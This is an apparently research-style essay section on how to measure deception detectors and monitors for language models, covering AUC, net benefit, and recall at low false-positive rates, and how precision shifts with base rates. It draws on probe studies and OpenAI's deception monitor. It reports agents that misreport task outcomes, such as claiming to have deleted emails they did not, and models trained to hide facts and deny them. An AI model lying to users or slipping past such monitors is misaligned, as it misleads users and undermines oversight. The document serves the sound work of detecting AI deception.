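The narrow, equal and wide detectors from the previous section all have an AUC of 0.95, but the AUC weighs misses against false alarms differently for each. At a base rate of one in a thousand, half of the weight in the equal-spread detector's AUC falls on cases where a miss is worse than about 15,000 false alarms. That figure is about 430,000 for the narrow detector and about 11,000 for the wide one. Few people who monitor a language model would weigh misses against false alarms in any of these ways.

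Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses one distribution of cost ratios for every classifier. It averages the lowest achievable cost over that distribution, divides by the same average for a useless classifier, and subtracts the result from 1, so that 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. Ideally, users supply the distribution. For those who can't, Hand proposes a default of Beta(2,2), which is symmetric and highest where the two errors cost the same. Unlike the AUC, the H-measure changes with the base rate, which Hand considers necessary in a measure of cost.

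The default distribution suits rare events poorly. It gives a probability of only about 0.03% to a miss being more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Even the distribution Hand suggests for people who think misses are worse peaks where a miss is only three times as bad. In their software manual, Anagnostopoulos and Hand now recommend a different default, meant to treat misses and false alarms in a balanced way when one class is much rarer than the other.

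In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that people always use the best threshold for their costs. They think this is too optimistic, since many users don't know how to find that threshold, and the best one on validation data may not be the best on new data. They instead draw the cost ratio and the threshold separately, with every cost ratio equally likely and the threshold set at the score of a randomly chosen output. The expected cost then falls linearly as the AUC rises, and the distribution of cost ratios is the same for every classifier. They also point out that Hand's criticism doesn't apply to the AUC as a measure of ranking.

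The reply shows that the AUC can be a consistent average, but the average is over thresholds that nobody looking for rare events would use. Half of the time, a threshold set at the score of a random output flags more than half of all outputs. Flach and colleagues have a better case against the H-measure. They show that it is a variation on an older measure by Drummond and Holte, the area under the cost curve. The cost curve plots the lowest achievable cost against a single number that combines the base rate and the cost ratio. Hand's H-measure separates the base rate from the cost ratio and replaces a uniform distribution with a Beta distribution. Flach and colleagues see no stronger justification for either change.

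### Net benefit

Medical statisticians usually express the same trade as net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced in *Decision curve analysis*. They start from the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, called the threshold probability, p_t. Someone who would accept treatment at a 10% risk is willing to see nine healthy people treated for each sick one. The odds p_t / (1 − p_t) therefore equal the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. In the form given by *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*,

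net benefit = π·TPR − (1 − π)·FPR·p_t / (1 − p_t)

For the example detector, a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, so p_t is 1/101. At the threshold that minimizes the weighted total of errors, the detector catches 57 lies per 100,000 outputs and raises 1,566 false alarms, which offset 1,566/100, or about 16, of the lies caught. The net benefit is 41 per 100,000 outputs, or 0.00041, the same as for a detector that catches 41 lies and raises no false alarms.

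On this scale, a perfect detector scores 100, flagging nothing scores 0, and flagging everything scores −899. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the example detector scores −15, which is worse than having no detector, even though its AUC is 0.95.

Decision curve analysis flags every case whose predicted probability is above p_t, so it also tests whether the probabilities are accurate. Suppose the example detector learned its probabilities from data in which half the outputs were lies, and its operator flags everything above 1/101. It would then flag 79% of honest outputs, for a net benefit of about −692 per 100,000. Its ranking of outputs would be unaffected, and dividing the predicted odds by 999 to match the real base rate would correct the probabilities. Honesty classifiers trained on balanced data face this risk if their operators treat the scores as probabilities.

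This is one reason Van Calster and colleagues want developers of medical models to report a calibration plot and net benefit alongside the AUC. They say a performance measure should, first, be "proper", meaning that the correct probabilities get the best expected score, and second, either describe statistical performance alone or correctly account for the costs of errors. Of the 32 measures they reviewed, 17 meet both conditions and only the F1 score meets neither. They fault the PR area and the partial AUC on the second condition because both include an unstated judgement about costs.

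Their worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Guidelines often recommend a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 of 894 patients, including 164 with benign tumours, and missed 20 cancers. Its net benefit was 0.44. The same counts give 0.43 for performing advanced surgery on everyone. The difference is equivalent to correctly treating about 13 more cancers among the 894 patients. This gain is much smaller than one might expect from an AUC of 0.91, because treating everyone is already a good policy when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and half the patients have cancer.

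Van Calster and colleagues also warn against using the rarity of an event as a substitute for misclassification costs. Those costs depend on the decision being made, not on how common lies are in the population, so the rarity of lies does not make missing one more or less harmful. Rarity still affects where the threshold belongs, because the slope rule includes both the base rate and the costs.

### Scores for a single threshold

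Researchers who have chosen a threshold often summarise the confusion matrix in one number that involves no stated costs. Three are common:

- F1, the harmonic mean described earlier, equals 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the classifier's verdicts and the true labels. It equals (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)], and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing.
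- The geometric mean is √(recall × specificity). OpenAI has used its square.

For the example detector at a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 50%, they respond very differently to the base rate:

| Score | Base rate 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| MCC | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Geometric mean | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The geometric mean stays the same, as do recall and specificity, while F1 falls with precision. The MCC first rises and then falls. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) shows that the MCC approaches zero as one class disappears, for any fixed recall and specificity below 1. Some papers, including the one by Hermary and colleagues, rescale the MCC to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, guessing scores 0.5, and the example detector's 0.15 becomes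 0.58.

Chicco and Jurman prefer the MCC because a high value guarantees that recall, specificity, precision and the share of correct negative verdicts are all high. On records of hepatitis C patients, their classifier had an AUC of 0.78 but an MCC of only 0.135 and a precision close to zero. This is a useful warning, but the AUC covers all thresholds, while they calculated the MCC only at 0.5, a cut-off they admit is a convention. A low MCC there can reflect a badly placed cut-off as well as a poor classifier. They also recommend the MCC specifically for studies where positives and negatives matter equally, which is seldom true of lies and honest answers.

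In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026) recommend, for similar reasons, that papers supplement the AUC with precision and recall for each class and the F1 score averaged over both classes. They predicted which of 17,018 patients in hospital with COVID-19 would need a machine to replace their kidney function, as 9.5% did. The AUC was 0.927, but precision was 0.53 and recall only 0.36. The recall shows that the model missed nearly two-thirds of the patients who needed the machine. Readers couldn't tell this from the average F1 of 0.69, which also wouldn't help them decide whether a lower threshold would be better.

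The scores do more harm when someone uses them to choose the threshold. Each one then imposes a cost ratio of its own. Here is the example detector at a base rate of one in a thousand, with the net benefit again assuming that a miss costs 100 false alarms:

| Threshold that maximises | FPR | Recall | Precision | Net benefit per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 0.07% | 19% | 22% | 18 |
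| MCC | 0.04% | 16% | 27% | 15 |
| Geometric mean | 12% | 88% | 0.7% | −35 |
| Net benefit | 1.6% | 57% | 3.5% | 41 |

Maximising F1 would be right if a miss were as bad as about nine false alarms, and maximising the geometric mean would be right if a miss were as bad as 999. The Youden index, which is recall plus specificity minus 1, picks the same threshold as the geometric mean here. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) tested a threshold chosen by the Youden index on data from a long-running heart study, in which 30% of the 4,658 people died of heart disease within 30 years. The index gave a cut-off of 31% predicted risk. As the risk at which a patient would choose treatment moved away from 31%, the resulting yes-or-no test soon became worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

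F1, like most single-threshold scores, can also get worse when a model's probabilities become more accurate. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities to fit their patients and kept the threshold at 10%, measures of the probabilities improved, but accuracy, F1 and the MCC got worse. The correction had moved more patients above the threshold, which is what someone should want if they consider a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

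### When nobody knows the costs

All of this assumes that someone can estimate the cost of a miss. Hand, who wants costs made explicit, admits that they are usually very hard to determine, even in banking, where one might expect to find them in the accounts. They are harder still to determine for dishonesty, because a missed lie may be a trivial overstatement in one case and conceal sabotage in another. The base rate is uncertain too, so a precise threshold calculated from guesses at these quantities would deserve little trust.

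The usual reply is to report results over a range of thresholds. Clinicians from different countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds for ADNEX between 5% and 40%, which equate one miss with between 19 false alarms (at 5%) and 1.5 (at 40%). The model did better than treating everyone or no one across that range, so the clinicians didn't have to agree on a threshold. A decision curve shows this by plotting net benefit against p_t.

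Uncertainty about the base rate does not need a separate graph. The slope rule multiplies the odds of honesty by the cost ratio, so a tenfold drop in the base rate has almost the same effect on the best threshold as a tenfold drop in the cost of a miss. Dividing the net benefit by the base rate, which gives a perfect detector a score of 100%, makes the result depend only on that product. For the three detectors with an AUC of 0.95, each at its best threshold and a base rate of one in a thousand:

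| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Narrow | Equal | Wide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0% | 12% | 53% |
| 100 | 17% | 41% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 76% | 80% |

The middle row is also very nearly right for a base rate of one in 10,000 when a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as somewhere between 10 and 999 false alarms should choose the wide detector and doesn't need a more exact estimate. Above 999, the narrow detector is the better choice. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the narrow detector is best left switched off.

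A range may still leave several classifiers to choose from. Provost and Fawcett would keep every classifier that touches the convex hull of all the ROC curves, since a classifier below the hull does not have the lowest expected cost for any combination of base rate and misclassification costs. The operator can then choose among the classifiers kept once the system is in use, and change the choice as conditions change.

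Sometimes a fixed review budget determines the threshold. If a team can read only 200 of every 100,000 outputs, it has to set the threshold so that the detector flags 200. At that threshold, the example detector would catch about 27 of the 100 lies. The team can set the threshold without deciding how much catching a lie is worth, but it has to decide that when it considers hiring another reviewer.

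## Does a high AUC carry over to low false-positive rates? Results from honesty classifiers

The narrow, equal and wide detectors all have an AUC of 0.95, but at a strict threshold one catches about a hundred times as many lies as another. These detectors are mathematical constructions, though, and if real honesty classifiers with a high AUC also had high recall at low false-positive rates, much of the dispute over measures would make no practical difference.

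A high AUC carries over to low false-positive rates in some published results but not in others. Among classifiers with an AUC of about 0.94 or more, recall at a false-positive rate of 1% ranges from 18% to over 90%. Some of this variation comes from differences in how researchers count false positives and which honest outputs they test on.

### An AUC of 0.979 and a recall of 19%

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and put them under pressure that might lead them to misreport the outcome. The pressure could be an order from someone in authority, a broken tool or a limit on how often the agent could query a service. One agent used up its query allowance, deleted nothing, and told the user that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

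A language model acting as judge compared what each agent told the user with the record of what the agent had seen and done. The judge labelled misleading reports as falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment (leaving out a known problem) or equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). An agent that admitted it had failed did not count as deceptive.

To train probes, Zhang and colleagues fed whole trajectories (records of an agent's run) through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and recorded its activations at one layer. The probes therefore use the activations of a model processing the transcript, not those of the agent that lied. Real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so the researchers had another model write extra deceptive dialogues and honest counterparts from 12 templates. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each kind of deception.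 Each probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) that the agent wrote, and the trajectory's score is the highest of these.

The test used 332 real trajectories from Google's Gemini models. For comparison, the table adds what a detector with the same AUC would catch if its honest and dishonest scores had equal spread:

| | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 2% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
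| Falsification probe (37 positives, 295 negatives) | 0.979 | 18.9% (7) | 56.8% (21) | 100% (37) |
| Equal-spread detector | 0.979 | 71% | 79% | 89% |
| Combined detector (39 positives, 293 negatives) | 0.943 | 17.9% (7) | 35.9% (14) | 74.4% (29) |
| Equal-spread detector | 0.943 | 46% | 57% | 72% |

At the strictest setting, the falsification probe caught 7 of 37 deceptive trajectories (19%). The 95% confidence interval for that recall runs from 8% to 35%, and even the upper end is only half of what the equal-spread detector would catch. Recall then climbs to 100% within a four-percentage-point increase in the false-positive rate. The narrow detector has the same pattern.

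The combined detector raises an alarm when any of the three probes crosses its threshold. At the 5% setting, the falsification probe alone catches all 37 of its positives. The combined detector has two more positives to detect but catches only 29 of the 39, so adding the other two probes lost at least eight detections. This is probably because the extra probes add false alarms, and all the thresholds must be raised to keep the total within the same limit.

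### False alarms per turn and per trajectory

The recall figures in that table are shares of trajectories, but the false-positive rates are shares of turns. A turn is one step in a run, in which the agent writes something and usually calls a tool. An honest trajectory with many turns gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags a share f of honest turns, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in T turns is

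1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If f is 1%, this gives a false-alarm rate per trajectory of 15% for 16 turns (the average length in AgentDecept), 18% for 20 turns, and 45% for 60 turns (the longest run allowed). To keep false alarms to 1% of 20-turn trajectories, f would have to be about 0.05%. By this calculation, the falsification probe looks almost useless, because its recall of 19% is hardly higher than the recall from flagging trajectories at random.

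If the probe's AUC was computed on the same trajectories, as the counts of positives and negatives suggest, far fewer honest trajectories contained a false alarm than the 44 or so that independent errors would have produced. There are 37 × 295, or 10,915, pairs of a deceptive and an honest trajectory, and an AUC of 0.979 means that the probe ranks about 229 of them the wrong way round. At the 1% setting it misses 30 deceptive trajectories, so each honest trajectory above the threshold ranks above at least those 30. Eight such trajectories would account for at least 240 wrong pairs, which is too many, so at most seven honest trajectories, or 2.4%, contained a false alarm.

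Either the false alarms are concentrated in a few trajectories, or the turns used to set the threshold have higher scores than the turns in the honest test trajectories. The results table does not give the false-positive rate per trajectory, which would show how far off the calculation that assumes turns are independent is.

The right unit depends on what an alarm triggers. If someone reads the whole conversation after an alarm, the relevant rate is the share of honest conversations with at least one alarm. If the alarm blocks a single message, the false-positive rate per message is more useful. In either case, recall and the false-positive rate should use the same unit, and a paper should specify the unit used for its AUC.

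### Probes that kept a high recall

The best-known result in which a high AUC does carry over to a low false-positive rate comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained a probe on simple factual statements, each paired with a prompt telling the model to be honest or to deceive, and tested it on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. The probe scores each response by averaging over its tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and answers. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, summarise the outcome as an AUC of up to 0.99, with 95–99% of deceptive answers caught.

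In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could match the published recall only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the original paper. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary responses. The original paper described averaging the scores within each response, then choosing the threshold that 1% of responses exceed. With the original paper's method, recall on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

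This is another mismatch of units, between tokens and responses. Since recall fell, the corrected threshold must be higher, so the original one had been flagging more than 1% of ordinary responses. This is plausibly because long responses supply most of the tokens, while short responses have more extreme averages because they contain fewer tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small choices, such as which layer to use, could change recall greatly.

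A recall of 73% is still far higher than the 19% in AgentDecept, but the 1% false-positive limit applies to everyday chat. Honest answers in the same role-playing scenarios would be a harder test, because they share the setting and tone of the lies.

Cundy and Gleave provide a second favourable case. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains some background facts, usually including an awkward one, a question about them, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. Their detector is a logistic regression on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's open-weight models. In training, it would decide which answers go to an expensive labeller who can spot lies. Its recall rose from 35% with no false positives to 99.8% at a false-positive rate of 25%.

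At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught about 91% of the deceptive answers. At a threshold meant to give a rate of 0.1%, it caught about 68%, but when the rate on the full dataset was actually about 0.1%, it caught only 50%. The figures differ because Cundy and Gleave set the threshold on about 300 validation examples, too few to measure a rate that low.

Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.985. An equal-spread detector with that AUC would catch 77% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1% and 49% at 0.1%. The AUC was therefore a good guide to this detector's performance at low false-positive rates, and if anything slightly understated it. The task was fairly easy, since the detector's training and test examples came from the same dataset, and Cundy and Gleave counted an answer as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradicted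 it.

Cooney and colleagues then tried a harder setting. They trained 13 versions of two open-weight models to hide something about themselves. One version assumes that the user is female and relies on that in its reasoning, but denies it when asked. They compared a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type with a new one that first asks the model whether it lied in its last message, then uses its activations as it answers. Both used thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary chat. The figures are medians:

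| Probe | AUC, lies on instruction | AUC, trained liars | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained liars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up question | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so guessing scores 0.5. At 0.52, recall exceeds the false-positive rate by only 4 percentage points; at 0.65, the gap is 30 points. The two probes have the same AUC on the trained liars, but at their thresholds one is close to useless and the other is still fairly useful. Balanced accuracy alone can't show whether the curves have different shapes or the thresholds fall at different points on the new data.

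### Lies on instruction and spontaneous lies

A classifier can also have a high AUC and still fail completely on one kind of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended Cundy and Gleave's work to larger models. In one part of the study, two Llama models wrote their own truthful and deceptive answers to DolusChat questions. Models trained to be honest seldom lie without being told to, so the researchers often added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response". Some answers misled the user without such an instruction, and the researchers analysed these separately.

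The comparison uses a paired AUC, the chance that a deceptive answer scores above the truthful answer to the same question. Spontaneous lies tend to come from particular scenarios, so pairing keeps differences between scenarios from affecting the result.

| | 8B model | 70B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive answers in the test set | 2,979 | 2,928 |
| Spontaneous lies among them | 271 (9%) | 122 (4%) |
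| AUC, all lies pooled | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Paired AUC on spontaneous lies, detector trained on the model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Paired AUC on spontaneous lies, detector trained on the original DolusChat answers | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Spontaneous lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

On instructed lies, the paired AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00. On spontaneous lies, the detectors trained on the original DolusChat answers were within the margin of error of chance. The detectors trained on the model's own answers did somewhat better, particularly for the larger model, but 2% of 122 lies is only two or three.

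The pooled AUC can stay high because spontaneous lies make up so few of the positives, like severe dishonesty in the earlier example. A detector that ranked every instructed lie above every honest answer and guessed on the spontaneous ones would have a pooled AUC of 0.955 on the 8B test set and 0.979 on the 70B one, close to the published 0.94 and 0.98. The detector's AUC depends heavily on the share of spontaneous lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that 27–29% of the deceptive answers they generated were uninstructed, a larger share than in the test sets. At 28%, the same detector would have an AUC of 0.86.

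Instructed lies may also be unusually easy to recognise. Several of the deceptive answers printed in the paper include stage directions, such as a nervous laugh or a lowered voice. A probe could learn to detect this kind of performance and then miss a lie that sounds like an ordinary business email.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies are subtle. Many mislead by omission or euphemism, and some barely qualify as lies. In one example, a logistics system has let through explosives disguised as religious artefacts. The answer labelled deceptive discloses this in almost the same words as the truthful one, and the detector scores the two within 0.01 of each other. Some of the misses may reflect doubtful labels. But a monitor for a deployed model has to look for lies the model tells without being instructed to,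 and these contribute least to the pooled AUC.

Other evidence suggests that no single probe will do well on every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyses 2,000 probes and finds that choosing the best single probe for all kinds raised the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best one for each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because it comes from choosing the best probes after seeing the results, but targeted probes also often did better on synthetic data when the kind of deception was known in advance. Training one probe on a wider range of lies may not solve this. When Cooney and colleagues tried it, the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others.

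### Which measures reveal the problem

In these results, a high AUC can mislead for three separate reasons: the shape of the ROC curve, a mixture of easy and hard lies, and honest test outputs that are too easy to classify. Critics of the full AUC propose measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate, but this reveals only the effect of curve shape.

Recall does not show whether a test set mixes easy and hard lies, because the more common kind dominates it. If 4% of the lies in a test set are spontaneous and the rest are instructed, a detector that catches every instructed lie and no spontaneous one has a recall of 96%.

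Adding easy honest outputs to a test set inflates recall at a fixed false-positive rate. In the earlier case, the example detector's test set gains 900,000 harmless outputs that score below every lie. A false-positive rate of 1% now allows 9,999 false alarms, all of which come from the original 99,900 honest outputs. That is about 10% of those outputs, so the threshold drops and recall rises from 50% to 85%, although the detector hasn't changed. Adding these outputs leaves the area under the PR curve unchanged, but the area would rise if a researcher replaced the difficult honest outputs with easy ones.

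A detector's false-positive rate can depend heavily on the choice of honest outputs, which matters for probes whose threshold comes from ordinary chat. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on the original DolusChat answers and applied it to answers that the 8B model had written itself. At thresholds set for high recall, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers. For models with more than a billion parameters, detectors tested on the same kind of text they had trained on flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers while catching 90% of the lies.

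| Reason the AUC misleads | Does overall recall at 1% FPR reveal it? | Measure that does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of the ROC curve | Yes | Recall at several low false-positive rates, or a ROC curve with a logarithmic axis |
| Mixture of easy and hard lies | No | Recall for each kind of lie, all at one threshold |
| Easy honest outputs | No | False-positive rate for each source of honest outputs, all at one threshold |

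Using one threshold throughout is important because thresholds chosen separately for each kind of lie or each source of honest outputs can only be used by someone who already knows which case they are dealing with.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies directly tests whether AUC predicts recall at low false-positive rates. *Beyond Liars' Bench* reports recall only at a default threshold of 0.5 and leaves strict false-positive limits to future work. A direct test would rank many honesty classifiers on the same outputs, separately by AUC and by recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and measure how well the rankings agree.

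Much of the material for the 1% comparison already exists, because Cooney and colleagues have released their datasets and trained detectors, which cover four methods and up to 31 models. Their main test set has about 5,000 answers, roughly half of them honest, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to about 25 false alarms. That is enough for a rough ranking, although the honest answers come from only 64 different system prompts and are not fully independent. Measuring a 0.1% rate would take tens of thousands of honest outputs, preferably from real use. All the lies in the main test set were prompted. The test sets for models trained to lie have only 100 to 190 questions each, so even a 1% limit there would depend on one or two answers.

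The labels would need checking first. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check on one part of Liars' Bench, an earlier collection of tests for lie detectors, and it flagged 13% of the "honest" labels as wrong. The check may have been mistaken in some of these cases. But if all the flagged answers were lies, even a perfect detector would have a measured recall of only about 8% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

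The researchers should then repeat the comparison within each kind of lie and each source of honest outputs. If the two rankings agree within these groups but not when everything is pooled, curve shape matters little for choosing between detectors, and a separate AUC for each group is enough. If the rankings disagree even for a single kind of lie tested against a single source of honest outputs, the shape of the curves causes the disagreement, and only measurements at low false-positive rates will identify the better detector.

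## Does precision measured on a test set hold in deployment?

Supporters of the PR curve prefer it because it changes with the base rate, as does the share of alarms that are false, while supporters of the ROC curve prefer a measure that stays the same so they can compare classifiers across datasets. This disagreement matters little if a classifier's recall and false-positive rate are the same in deployment as in testing, because anyone can then calculate precision at a new base rate from the test results. If those rates change, neither the test-set precision nor the ROC curve describes the classifier in use.

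### Restating precision for another base rate

The odds that an alarm is correct are the ratio of true alarms to false ones, which is the odds of dishonesty multiplied by TPR / FPR. If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, only the odds of dishonesty differ between the test set and deployment. It follows that

odds in deployment = odds on the test set × (odds of dishonesty in deployment / odds of dishonesty on the test set)

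A reader who knows the precision on a test set and the test set's base rate can therefore calculate the precision at another base rate without knowing the recall or the false-positive rate. For the example detector, the odds that a flag is correct are 50 to 1 on a half-and-half test set and 50 to 999 at a base rate of one in a thousand, which is the precision of 4.8% calculated earlier.

*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) tested this conversion on simulated data. A PR curve from 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, rescaled point by point, closely matched the curve measured with only 500 positives. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes calculating precision as if every test set had the same reference ratio of positives to negatives. This keeps the PR curve's emphasis on false alarms and makes results comparable across datasets if researchers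 agree on the ratio.

Most developers don't know their base rate well enough to pick one value. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, recommend giving precision over a plausible range. Their subject is fraud by AI-generated impersonation in calls and messages, but the arithmetic is the same. They imagine 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks:

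| Base rate of attacks | Legitimate interactions left alone | Attacks stopped | Legitimate interactions interrupted | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

If attacks become ten times rarer, the defence can interrupt only a tenth as many legitimate interactions if it is to keep the same precision. Ho and colleagues also advise giving separate figures wherever base rates differ, for instance for each type of action that callers request. Checking only high-value requests, such as large transfers, can improve precision by raising the base rate of attacks among the interactions checked.

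Building a test set with the real base rate is often too expensive, as *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) explains. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a test set with 100 positives needs about a million labelled negatives. The paper recommends converting the measured precision to other base rates and plotting it against the base rate on a logarithmic axis.

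The conversion has also worked on real data. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, studied a program that searches share-price data for sudden moves caused by economic announcements. Official calendars show which detections were real. Precision was 100% on the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, all of which had announcements. It was 91% on the first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had an announcement, and 18.3% on a wider set of business days, only 10.5% of which had one. Averaging the first two precision figures would have predicted 95.5% for the wider set.

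The formula gives a precision of 17.7% for the third set, but Huang and colleagues used the recall measured in that same set, which nobody would know before deployment. Converting from the first Fridays alone is a fairer test and gives 21%. The Federal Reserve dates don't help, because any detector has a precision of 100% on a set without negatives. This detector had a false-positive rate of about 36%.

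### OpenAI's deception monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% for the monitor of the model's written reasoning, measured on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. In the sample representative of real use, the monitor flagged 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, and 4.8% of those from o3. The share of those flags that were correct may differ from 81%, because precision depends on how common deception is in the data.

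Checking that assumption requires knowing what share of the internal dataset was deceptive. If half of it was, a precision of 81% means recall was 4.26 times the false-positive rate (0.81/0.19), which makes the false-positive rate 19.7%. But the classifier flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's real traffic, so the false-positive rate there was at most 2.1%, unless it was higher than recall.

The published figures fit any of three explanations. Most of the conversations in the dataset may have been honest. If the monitor's false-positive rate there was also 2.1% or less, at most about 10% of the conversations were deceptive. The honest conversations may have been harder to judge than ordinary traffic, as they would be if OpenAI had chosen them to resemble deception. The unit may also matter, since OpenAI describes the dataset in conversations and the flags in responses. If each conversation has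 ten responses and the errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 2.1% per response becomes 19% per conversation.

They also leave the precision on real traffic wide open. The table assumes that recall was 84% for both models and that the monitor wrongly flagged the same share of each model's honest responses:

| False-positive rate on traffic | gpt-5-thinking: share deceptive | gpt-5-thinking: precision | o3: share deceptive | o3: precision |
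| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 77% | 5.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 53% | 4.6% | 80% |
| 1.5% | 0.7% | 29% | 4.0% | 70% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 5% | 3.4% | 60% |

For gpt-5-thinking, raising the false-positive rate by 1.5 percentage points changes the result from most flags being right to nearly all being wrong. The comparison between the two models depends less on the false-positive rate. o3 is more deceptive in every row, and the ratio between the models is larger than the ratio of their flag rates. The monitor flagged o3 2.3 times as often, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, o3 would have been deceptive about 3.5 times as often. The comparison would not hold if the monitor misread o3's reasoning more often than gpt-5-thinking's, because some of the difference would then be false alarms.

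### When recall and the false-positive rate change

The simulations by Richardson and colleagues kept the scores within each class the same while changing the base rate. Fawcett and Flach (2005) argue in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* that whether this is realistic depends on why the base rate changes. In one of their examples, an infection causes symptoms. During an epidemic more people are infected, but each infected person has much the same symptoms as before, so a test based on symptoms keeps its recall and false-positive rate. In their other example, someone plays golf only when the weather is pleasant and they are free. If golf becomes more common, the weather or the person's commitments must have changed, and a classifier that uses those as inputs will probably have different error rates.

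Dishonesty resembles both examples. A lie may leave traces in a model's activations, much as an infection causes a fever. But models also lie more when a tool breaks or a user asks for something impossible, and those circumstances change the honest outputs too. If tools broke more often, models would produce more lies and also more honest admissions of failure. A classifier that had partly learned to recognise broken tools would flag both the lies and the admissions.

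Fawcett and Flach add that a class can contain groups whose proportions change. For example, fraudulent phone accounts include different kinds of fraud. If one kind grows faster than the others, recall changes even though each kind looks the same as before.

The same problem arises when researchers test a detector on instructed lies and deploy it against spontaneous ones. Suppose a detector flags 1% of honest outputs, 95% of instructed lies, and 9% of spontaneous lies, the share that Hollinsworth and colleagues found for their smaller model. On a balanced test set of instructed lies, its precision is 99%. Adjusting for a base rate of one lie per thousand outputs gives an estimate of 8.7%. If all the lies in deployment are spontaneous, the actual precision is 0.9%.

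*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Classifiers trained on spontaneous deception transferred better to instructed deception than the other way around. Spontaneous lies therefore look like the better training data, if researchers can collect enough of them. Success on instructed lies is also weak evidence that a classifier will catch the spontaneous lies that matter in deployment.

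Doctors call this variation the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. In one study, which compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. In another, which tests the general population, the rates are 72% and 8%. At a base rate of 10%, the first study's rates give a precision of 78% and the second's give 50%. Both figures use the same base rate, so adjusting for the base rate can't remove the difference.

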